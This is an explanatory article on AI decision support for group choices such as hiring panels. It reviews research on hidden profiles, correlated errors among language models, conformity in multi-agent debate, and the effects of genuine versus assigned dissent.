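# AI decision support that surfaces dissent, and when to return decisions to human deliberation

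## What it means for decision support to converge or to surface dissent

Decision support is any system that informs a decision that a person or group formally makes. Examples include credit scores, diagnostic software and chatbots that advise managers. Usually the system produces one recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it, which researchers call AI-as-advisor. A smaller body of work studies other designs. Some collect each person's judgement before anyone sees a colleague's, some raise objections or show several answers, and some keep minority views on record. Others withhold a recommendation and leave the decision to people.

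Convergence is the narrowing of several possible judgements to one. It can come from discussion, from adding up votes or scores, or from everyone following the same advice. A group that has to act must eventually converge, but the worry behind designs that surface dissent is that it will do so before it has used what its members know.

### A hiring panel with an AI ranking

Suppose a panel of three people has to fill one post. Software reads and ranks the applications, and each panel member receives the same list on the morning of the meeting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a similar system, introduced in 2023, that shows recruiters a list of recommended candidates before they search for themselves. Without the list, the three panel members might have disagreed about who was best, and that disagreement can disappear at several points in the process.

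Some disagreement may be lost inside the software. A ranking shows the panel the order of the candidates but not how close they are. The top two may be almost level, and a different model might have swapped them.

More dissent can be lost before the meeting, while each member reads alone. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, picking three of five candidates to interview each time. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and club memberships signalled race. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias. With no recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Participants worked alone, and the similar résumés gave them little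 reason to reject the advice, so a panel with an outstanding applicant might resist it more. Still, three colleagues who each rely on the same list will arrive in agreement, and it will look to them as if they had reached the same opinion independently.

During the meeting, a member may keep her doubts to herself or fail to mention a fact that only she knows. Aggregating the members' scores afterwards can also hide dissent. If the members score one candidate 7, 7 and 7 and another 9, 9 and 3, both average 7, and a chair who reads only the averages will not learn that one member found a serious problem with the second candidate.

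A panel that loses its disagreements after seeing an AI ranking can still choose better if the ranking is good enough. In the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI-led interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. That gain is large, although a final interview is itself a human judgement and is weak evidence of later job performance.

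A panel member who prefers the second-ranked candidate and argues for her is expressing genuine dissent, because the member holds that view. If the chair tells a member to attack the front-runner whatever he privately thinks, his objections are assigned dissent. A devil's advocate supplies this kind of dissent, and so does a program instructed to object. A minority view is a position with fewer supporters than the leading one, whether or not it is correct.

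The software could also leave the candidates unranked. A deferral rule determines, case by case, when a system withholds its decision or recommendation, for instance because two candidates' scores are too close or an applicant's career is unlike any in its training data. A hand-back follows, in which people make the decision themselves. They may deliberate, which means exchanging reasons before they decide, but a hand-back doesn't guarantee this, and they may simply vote.

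### The hidden profile

Psychologists have a standard way to measure what groups lose in discussion. In a hidden profile, a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give a schematic case with eleven equally convincing facts, seven in favour of option A and four in favour of option B. Applied to a hiring panel with two candidates, it looks like this:

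| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Balance | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 to 4 | B |
| Member Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 to 4 | B |
| Member Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 to 4 | B |
| The panel together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 7 to 4 | A |

Each member reasons correctly from the facts he or she has, and a vote before discussion gives B a unanimous win. X could correct this just by mentioning a2 and a3, because Y and Z would then each know five facts for A and four for B and ought to change their minds. But X prefers B and has no obvious reason to bring up points for A. An AI ranking could make things worse if the software had only the papers common to all three members. It would then have one fact for A and four for B, and its ranking would look like outside confirmation of the panel's mistake.

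In the experiment, students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and each rival had four; all three had four negative ones. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the rest, each member read only part of them, although the group together had all the information. The typical member of these groups saw two of A's eight positive attributes and all four of his negative ones. Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information.

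The students knew from the instructions that their colleagues might hold different facts, but this did not help much. Where the facts were split so that each member's share favoured candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% after it. Seven of the groups with split information chose A, but each had at least two members who had favoured A from the start, so these successes are weak evidence that discussion uncovered anything.

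Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to what people mention in discussion. A fact is more likely to come up when several people know it than when only one does, and people tend to mention whatever supports the option they already like. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) list several replications of the basic result and describe a second cause of the same error. Groups often skip the facts and negotiate over their members' initial preferences, which cannot lead to the right choice if all of those preferences are wrong.

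In these tasks, Stasser and Titus call an option "best" when most of the group's combined information supports it, and they state that this does not mean it is correct. The label therefore depends on how people value each fact. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) splits facts about three possible host cities among five group members. To check that people interpreted the facts as intended, the study had 119 outsiders rate each one from very negative to very positive. Hiring panels have no predetermined best option to check their choice against, and laboratory results apply to them only to the extent that their members hold different and relevant facts.

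### Why researchers question the AI-as-advisor arrangement

When AI acts as an advisor, a person makes the final decision, which matters for law and accountability. That person must also tell good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and people fall short at both.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortfall in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's answer and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Correct contrary advice came up in 21% of all cases and wrong contrary advice in 13%, so in every 100 cases people passed up about 14 chances to be corrected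 and abandoned a right answer two or three times.

So the larger loss here came from people sticking to their own answers, whereas in the hiring experiment people went along with almost any recommendation. The set-ups may explain the difference. In *Beyond AI advice*, the AI's advice conflicted with an answer the person already had. The résumé screeners saw the recommendations together with the candidates, so they had no earlier answer to defend. If this explanation is right, the timing of advice matters a good deal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues favour keeping the human and AI judgements apart and calling in a second person to break ties.

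*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has for some years been the main summary of how people perform with AI. This meta-analysis pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23). This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options.

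The combination of human and AI outperformed both parties when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments included a task of each kind. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice, a hypothesis that fits both results.

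Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, the results were similar. Humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and humans checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular hiring panel.

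The older data also allow a more hopeful reading. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse (g = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. But it is plausible that people cannot learn when to distrust an adviser if they never discover its mistakes, and hiring panels seldom learn how a rejected candidate would have done.

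These averages also come from a narrow range of designs. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave human and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses are evidence against that arrangement, but they don't show whether a system that surfaced disagreement, or stayed silent in some cases, would do better.

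### Three outcomes that studies measure

A design can "work" by improving decision quality, quality of discussion, or satisfaction. Decision quality is whether the choice was right, or best by a standard fixed beforehand. Quality of discussion is how many facts came up, how many options the group weighed, and who spoke. Satisfaction is how participants felt about the process, for example whether they thought it was fair or trusted the system. Readers often take an improvement in one as a sign of improvement in another, but there is little evidence to support this.

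Earlier studies found that groups whose members disagree at the outset exchange more information and show less overconfidence, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that many of these studies did not assess whether the groups made better decisions. Even complete information sharing may not lead to a good decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion that included every fact. The discussion was perfect by the usual measures of information sharing, yet its readers hardly ever picked the best candidate. As the title suggests, people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. A tool that only brings out more facts may therefore change a group's discussion without changing its decision.

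In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of groups whose discussion a large language model managed, both accuracy and some features of the discussion improved. The paper suggests that the changes in discussion may explain the gain in accuracy, but does not claim to have shown this.

People's opinions of a system are an even weaker guide to performance. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant, yet under certain conditions the AI's bias still influenced their choices. Agreement within a group is no more reliable, since the students who left their meeting more united behind candidate B had good reason to feel that it had gone well. *AutoAnalysis* excludes studies that measured only people's subjective experience, which is the right policy for a question about performance. Satisfaction needs separate evidence,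 but it can matter in its own right because people may refuse to use a process they resent.

The questions for the hiring panel are therefore which designs change its decision for the better, and when the system should leave the decision to its members.

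## Independent inputs and shared errors

The simplest way to preserve a panel's disagreements is to have each member judge alone and to combine the judgements afterwards. Combining them improves on a single judge only if the members make different mistakes. Independence makes that more likely but does not ensure it, since members who never speak to each other may still overrate the same candidate because they all read the same flattering reference.

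### Why several judgements can beat one

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, which is closer than any of the three. One identity governs every such case:

*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates*

The three squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, and their average is 375. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean of 105, is 350. The squared error of the group's average is 5² = 25, which equals 375 − 350. Because a variance is never negative, the squared error of the group's average can't exceed the average squared error of its members. It is lower by exactly the variance, which measures how much the members disagree.

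If all three people had used the same faulty source, and it added 20 to each estimate, they would answer 100, 130 and 145. The variance would still be 350, but the average would be 125, with a squared error of 625. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error they all share. The first person, who happens to be exactly right, would do better alone, but the group might have no way of knowing who that is.

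Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a majority vote. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time (exactly three are right in 31% of cases, four in 36% and all five in 17%). If they always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote helps only if each judge does better than chance and the judges' errors are not highly correlated. If five independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in just 32% of cases.

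Most real panels fall between full independence and total overlap. A formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits to Kish, writing in 1965, converts a number of judges n into an effective number of independent ones:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Here r is the correlation between the errors of two judges. With r = 0.6, five judges count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
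|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Once errors correlate at 0.6, going from five judges to fifteen adds almost nothing. The formula is exact for the noise in an average and only a rough guide for votes, but the accuracy of a vote also has a ceiling. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this ceiling for a model in which a shared hidden factor pushes all the judges towards error. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their hidden tendencies to err correlate at 0.6, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of about 75%, however many judges vote.

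### When people see one another's estimates

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about subjects such as population density and crime in Switzerland. The students estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. Those who saw the average or every estimate gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

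The identity explains how this can happen. If the people who answered 80, 110 and 125 each move halfway to their average, they answer 92.5, 107.5 and 115. The average squared error falls from 375 to 112.5 and the variance falls from 350 to 87.5, but the average stays at 105, so the individual estimates improve while the group's estimate does not. The group also loses a sign of its uncertainty, because a chair who sees a range of 92.5 to 115 will think the matter more settled than one who sees 80 to 125. Lorenz and colleagues found that, as the range narrowed, the truth tended to end up near its edge or outside it.

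Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* with an online experiment involving more than 1,300 participants. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, estimates again grew more alike, but the group's average became more accurate. This happened because people with better estimates tended to revise them less, so the rest of the group moved towards them. Suppose three people estimate 100, 130 and 145, and the first is the most accurate. If the first person doesn't change their estimate and the other two move halfway to the average of 125, the new average is about 121, which is closer to the truth.

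In centralised networks, where one person had contact with everybody, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, and the group's error was more likely to grow. An AI ranking that reaches every panel member on the same morning is in much the same position as that person. A good ranking helps the panel, but members can no longer correct its errors by comparing their judgements.

In both experiments, people who saw one another's estimates converged. The results differ on whether the average improved, and Becker and colleagues had the larger sample. Both experiments used questions with a numerical answer, which some participants knew better than others. Social influence should help less where confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as may well be the case when interviewers judge character.

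### How often language models make the same mistakes

A panel could consult several AI systems in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so, using more than 350 of them. In one set of results, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

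Some wrong options are tempting, and many people might choose them too. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people on this point. But the reason for the overlap matters little to someone who wants errors to cancel.

They also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. At that level, five models would be equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The correlation is probably overstated, since any oddity in the human rating counts as an error for both models. In a simulated labour market of 20 firms, each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, against 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of that gap is legitimate,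 because a weak applicant should do badly at most firms.

More recent models still share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company KAIKAKU, tested 67 models, including leading systems of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5%. A standard statistical model that used only the correlation between pairs of models predicted about 2%. An average over pairs does not show how many problems every model fails.

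Question format also affects how often models fail together. Among 79 science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form, but 10 that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer. A model guessing among listed options will sometimes be right by luck. Few decisions outside an exam come with listed options, so multiple-choice tests probably make a set of models look more varied than it would be in use.

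A majority vote can discard a correct answer that some of the voters gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. When the majority was wrong, a minority of models often had the right answer, but the vote count didn't indicate when to believe them.

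Models also share errors when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical questions and found that the errors of two models correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 after it limited the effect of extreme items. In contrast to Kim and colleagues' results, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

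Open-ended prompts have no wrong answers to count, so researchers measure how similar the responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 such prompts 50 times. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river.

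Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt will look alike, whatever ideas they contain. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. They also note that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people on creative tasks, and Kim and colleagues quote their finding that models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. Schaeffer and colleagues did find a river in 80% of the time metaphors they gathered from 15 newer models, but the rest contained many rarer ideas, and changing the prompt was enough to increase the variety.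 A panel that wants several different suggestions from an AI should probably ask for them explicitly.

### Whether debate protects a correct minority

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. One agent with a good argument could persuade the rest. To find out how often this happens, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: after being asked to reconsider, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

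Agents changed 37% of the answers when they were only asked to reconsider. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to another copy's answer once they could see it. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Across all the questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after full debate and exactly as often when each agent had reconsidered alone, although debate used 57% more text.

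Hao and colleagues then controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. With none correct, the agent was right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14%, two to 61%, and three to 89%, so the second correct peer helped far more than the first. GPT-4o is now an old model, and checks on two newer models showed the same kinds of switches in very different proportions.

A unanimous majority exerts even more pressure. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked small open models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly, then had three scripted peers give the same wrong answer. One model yielded in 8% of cases, two others in 25% and 39%, and a fourth in 90%. With only one wrong peer, no model yielded in more than 10% of cases.

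Ni and Zou also looked for traces of the middle step, here Spain, in the models' internal activity. In three of the four models, they could still detect it clearly after the model had switched to the majority's answer. They call this a represented premise, not a belief. Even so, agreement at the end of an AI debate can overstate how much the agents' own processing supports the answer.

So debate sometimes spreads a correct minority answer and sometimes suppresses it, and the two effects largely offset each other in the final vote. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes earlier work by Choi and colleagues in which debate and independent answering were about equally accurate when both used the same rule for combining answers. *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models judge whether answers were correct, found no debate that outperformed its strongest participant. Anyone who uses debate would be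 wise to save the answers given beforehand, since they are the only record of a minority that later switched to the majority's answer.

### When advice repeats what a person already knows

Overlap between a person and an AI also does harm because the person may not notice it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one alone puts the chance of disease at 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds almost nothing, and a doctor who takes it as confirmation will be far too confident.

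Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate. To study it, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of equally informative clues about an unknown quantity. A person knows the average of some of these clues, and an AI reports the average of a set that may include some of the same ones. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is, but combines the two averages as though the overlap were zero.

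Take a person with ten clues and an AI with five, four of which the person already has, so that the overlap is 0.8. Let the person's background knowledge be worth another ten clues, and set the scale so that someone with background knowledge alone has an expected squared error of 1. The formulas then give these results:

| | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.50 |
| Person who allows for the overlap | 0.49 |
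| Person who ignores the overlap | 0.53 |

A perfect reasoner would gain a little from the new information in the advice. But a person who ignores the overlap counts four clues twice and ends up worse off than with no advice.

The model implies that advice always helps when the overlap is below one half, even if the person neglects the correlation. Above one half, advice helps only if the AI is strong enough, and the required strength rises with the overlap. In the example, the AI would need more than twelve clues, which is more than the person has. With that many clues, the AI alone would do better than the two together.

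No experiment in the paper tests this theory, though Amin and colleagues cite one by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. The theory also assumes that people give the AI's advice its full weight. In the ten datasets described earlier, people mostly kept their own answers when the AI contradicted them, and someone who discounts advice double-counts shared evidence less. The danger is greatest when the AI agrees with the person, because the person then has no reason to discount its advice.

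They advise training AI systems to predict what people miss. Software that reads the same résumés as the hiring panel overlaps heavily with it almost by design, so its agreement with the panel's choice of candidate deserves less weight than it will probably get.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Each panel member could write down a score before opening the AI's ranking. The résumé screeners readily followed the AI, while people who had already answered were reluctant to change their answers. This supports scoring first, but the two groups' tasks differed too much to settle the matter.

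In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provide more direct evidence by testing three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. One had people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations from the AI did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, so a firm that chose its software by user satisfaction might well reject them.

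Deciding first has a drawback, because people who have committed to an answer also resist good advice. It makes most sense where the AI is not clearly better than the person. Whatever the AI's accuracy, the first scores also show afterwards how far the ranking shifted each member's judgment. AI agents may need a similar record. For one model in Ni and Zou's study, hiding the agent's own earlier answer raised the rate at which it yielded to wrong peers from 8% to 89%.

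**Hiding other people's answers.** Lorenz and colleagues' results support keeping estimates private until everyone has submitted one. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that people can benefit from seeing them afterwards, as long as no one person dominates. Both results are consistent with a procedure in which members submit their scores privately, see the full spread and then revise. The case for keeping AI agents separate is simpler, since Hao and colleagues got the same accuracy at lower cost when the agents did not exchange answers.

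Variety alone is a poor reason to add a model. Chen tested all 455 trios from a set of 15 models and found that, on a hard test, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Results were better when the models were about equally good. Errors correlated at 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and at 0.42 across answers from different models of similar accuracy. Three answers from one model therefore count as about 1.2 independent answers, while three from different models count as about 1.6, and the mixed trio was about 2.7 points more accurate. In *SLMJury*, the best trio of judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

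Easier ways of adding variety have a weaker record. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving one model a different reasoning strategy for each attempt at competition mathematics did not help. *Hidden Clones* proposes giving each family of models a single vote, so that five near-copies can't outvote two unrelated systems. This method has no advantage when all the families are the same size.

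A mix of people and machines may offer more useful variety than several machines do. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which people's decisions correlated more with other people's than with a machine's. They also simulated a design in which a second person breaks ties between a person and an AI. The benefits were largest when the first person and the AI were about equally accurate and their decisions did not correlate much.

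A panel could go further and give its members different material, so that one reads the references, another marks a work sample and a third conducts the interview. Their errors should then overlap less. But this also creates the conditions for a hidden profile, and judging privately does not protect against that. In the three-member example from the previous section, all three independent votes were wrong, so no way of averaging or counting them would have selected candidate A. For the panel to choose A, a member had to argue for A or at least mention a fact that the others did not have.

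## Genuine and assigned dissent in human groups

In that example, the panel needed someone to speak up for candidate A. Such dissent could help a group in two ways. It may supply the right answer, because the dissenter prefers the best candidate and keeps arguing until the others see why. Or it may make everyone search harder, so that a panel split between two mediocre candidates reviews its facts and finds a better third one. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has long argued that dissent improves the search. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she argues that it broadens the majority's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong.

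If dissent helps only by supplying the right answer, a dissenter who is wrong wastes the group's time, but if it helps by making people search, a chair should welcome almost any sincere disagreement.

The effect of dissent is hard to separate from the effect of having a member who is right, because a group with more varied opinions is also more likely to include such a member. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others that had this problem, in which three-person groups chose among three options. Groups whose members all disagreed found the best option half the time, compared with 5% of groups with a lone dissenter and none of the groups that agreed. But in the groups whose members all disagreed, each option was one member's preference, so one member must have preferred the best option.

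### A test with four candidates

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this by giving three-person groups four candidates to choose from. Students played the selection committee of an airline that needed a pilot for long-distance flights. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as concentrating well for long periods or being a know-it-all. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. The task was a hidden profile, so no member saw all ten attributes of any candidate. Each member saw four good and two bad attributes for A, B and D, but three good and three bad for C. In pretests, 87% of students who read everything chose C, compared with 11% of those who read only one member's share.

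The students memorised their share and named a favourite, and only then did the experimenters put them into groups. Members of every group therefore held the same balance of good and bad facts, and disagreed only because they weighed those facts differently. This let the experimenters create groups that disagreed without giving them better information. The students knew that one candidate was clearly best on the full evidence and that each of them held some unique facts. They had to decide unanimously and without their notes. The results for 135 groups were:

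| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All members prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and nobody prefers C | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The results partly support both accounts. Disagreement raised the success rate from 7% to 26% even when every member initially preferred a wrong answer. Including a member who preferred C, the right answer, raised it much further. The amount of disagreement made no difference, since groups split two against one and groups with three different favourites each succeeded about 43% of the time.

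The evidence that wrong dissenters help is fairly weak. The difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one fewer of those 46 groups had chosen C, and about three quarters of the groups still chose badly. The evidence that an advocate for C helps is much stronger. The benefit is also larger than one might expect, because these advocates knew no more than their colleagues and could not prove their case when the discussion began. An advocate outnumbered two to one would never have won if the groups had followed the majority, and C would have won a third of the time if each member's favourite had stood an equal chance. But the experimenters could not assign preferences at random, so the students who preferred C may have differed from the rest in other ways that helped their groups.

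Videotapes of the meetings suggest that dissent had its effect by prompting fuller discussion. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% in groups that agreed, and repeated those facts about twice as often. They also talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. In one group that agreed, the members mentioned no facts; they compared favourites, found that these matched, and ended the discussion.

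Schulz-Hardt and colleagues combined facts mentioned, repetitions and time into a measure of discussion intensity. They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether an intermediate step explains the link between a cause and a result. The link between dissent and choosing C almost vanished once they allowed for how much a group had talked about C. To find out why groups without an advocate talked about C, they measured how intensely each group discussed the other three candidates, and this accounted for the difference. Members who argued at length over A, B and D seem to have eventually discussed C as well. Where one member preferred C, discussion of the other candidates did not explain the extra talk about C, presumably because that member kept bringing C up.

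Dissent also made discussions less one-sided. Groups that disagreed were less inclined to repeat facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preference. Statistically, this mattered less than the intensity of discussion. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups discussed more facts without deciding better, and they conclude that more discussion helps only if it is also less biased. A mediation analysis also can't show which came first, because a group may talk about C because it is already starting to favor C.

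The extra discussion took nearly 11 minutes per decision. A panel filling one post can easily spare the time, but a team that makes 40 such decisions a day would need another seven hours.

### Experiments in which disagreement did not help

Stasser and Titus had tried the same idea in their 1985 study of student presidents. In some groups, every member's facts favoured candidate B. In others, the facts led two members towards B and two towards C, and Stasser and Titus expected this conflict to bring out more information. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 12% of the groups with conflict chose the best candidate, A, compared with 24% of the groups with consensus. The gap amounts to only a few groups, but it does not support the idea that conflict helps.

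Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that each side had two members, so everyone had an ally, and people with allies may be less open to persuasion. The second, more serious explanation is that the facts often did not lead members to the intended preferences. Brodbeck and colleagues report that members' actual preferences matched the plan in at most about a quarter of the groups. If that is right, many of the "conflict" groups had little conflict, and the experiment was a poor test of dissent.

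A later study is harder to dismiss. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, gave a modified version of the pilot task to 30 groups of three people who already knew each other. He arranged the facts so that the members either shared a favourite or had three different ones. Before the task, he taught some groups to value facts that only one person knew, and others to look beyond their first preference. Across all 30 groups, dissent did not improve decisions. It seemed to help in the ten groups that had no lesson, but that result would not pass a conventional significance test. With so few groups, the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the earlier experiment.

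Klocke found that both lessons led groups to bring up more facts, but neither led to better decisions. Groups did better when their members valued facts that were new to them or that counted against their own favourites. The number of facts they mentioned made almost no difference. Dissent made the discussion more partisan, because members argued for their own candidates. But it also made members fairer when they weighed the evidence for themselves, because each had heard someone argue for a different candidate.

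In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, dissent had reduced partisanship in the discussion too. Klocke suggests that the students there held weak preferences, since they had much the same facts and differed only in how they weighed them. His own participants had different facts from one another, and so better reasons for their favourites. When people meet disagreement, they may reconsider if their preference is slight but argue if it is firm. Experienced interviewers who have each spent an hour with the candidates probably have firm preferences, so a panel chair should expect them to argue for their favourites.

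### Playing the devil's advocate

A panel whose members all agree has no genuine dissent to draw on, but the chair can assign someone to dissent. In 1587, the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens to testify, a writer who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, though there is no way to check.

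She and her colleagues compared genuine with assigned dissent in two experiments. In one, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation the victim of an injury should receive. Everyone initially favoured a low award, under $150,000. The messages each participant saw were scripted. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award as a personal opinion, or argued for one as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments for a high award were word for word the same in both cases.

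Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their initial position. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, call this cognitive bolstering. When people know that an objector is playing a role, they rehearse the case for what they already believe. A hiring panel might answer every objection a devil's advocate raises to the leading candidate and end up favouring her more strongly than before.

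One possible reason is that a sincere objection, unlike a staged one, provides evidence beyond its arguments, because it shows that somebody who read the same file reached a different conclusion. If that were the whole explanation, a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position should be as effective as a genuine dissenter.

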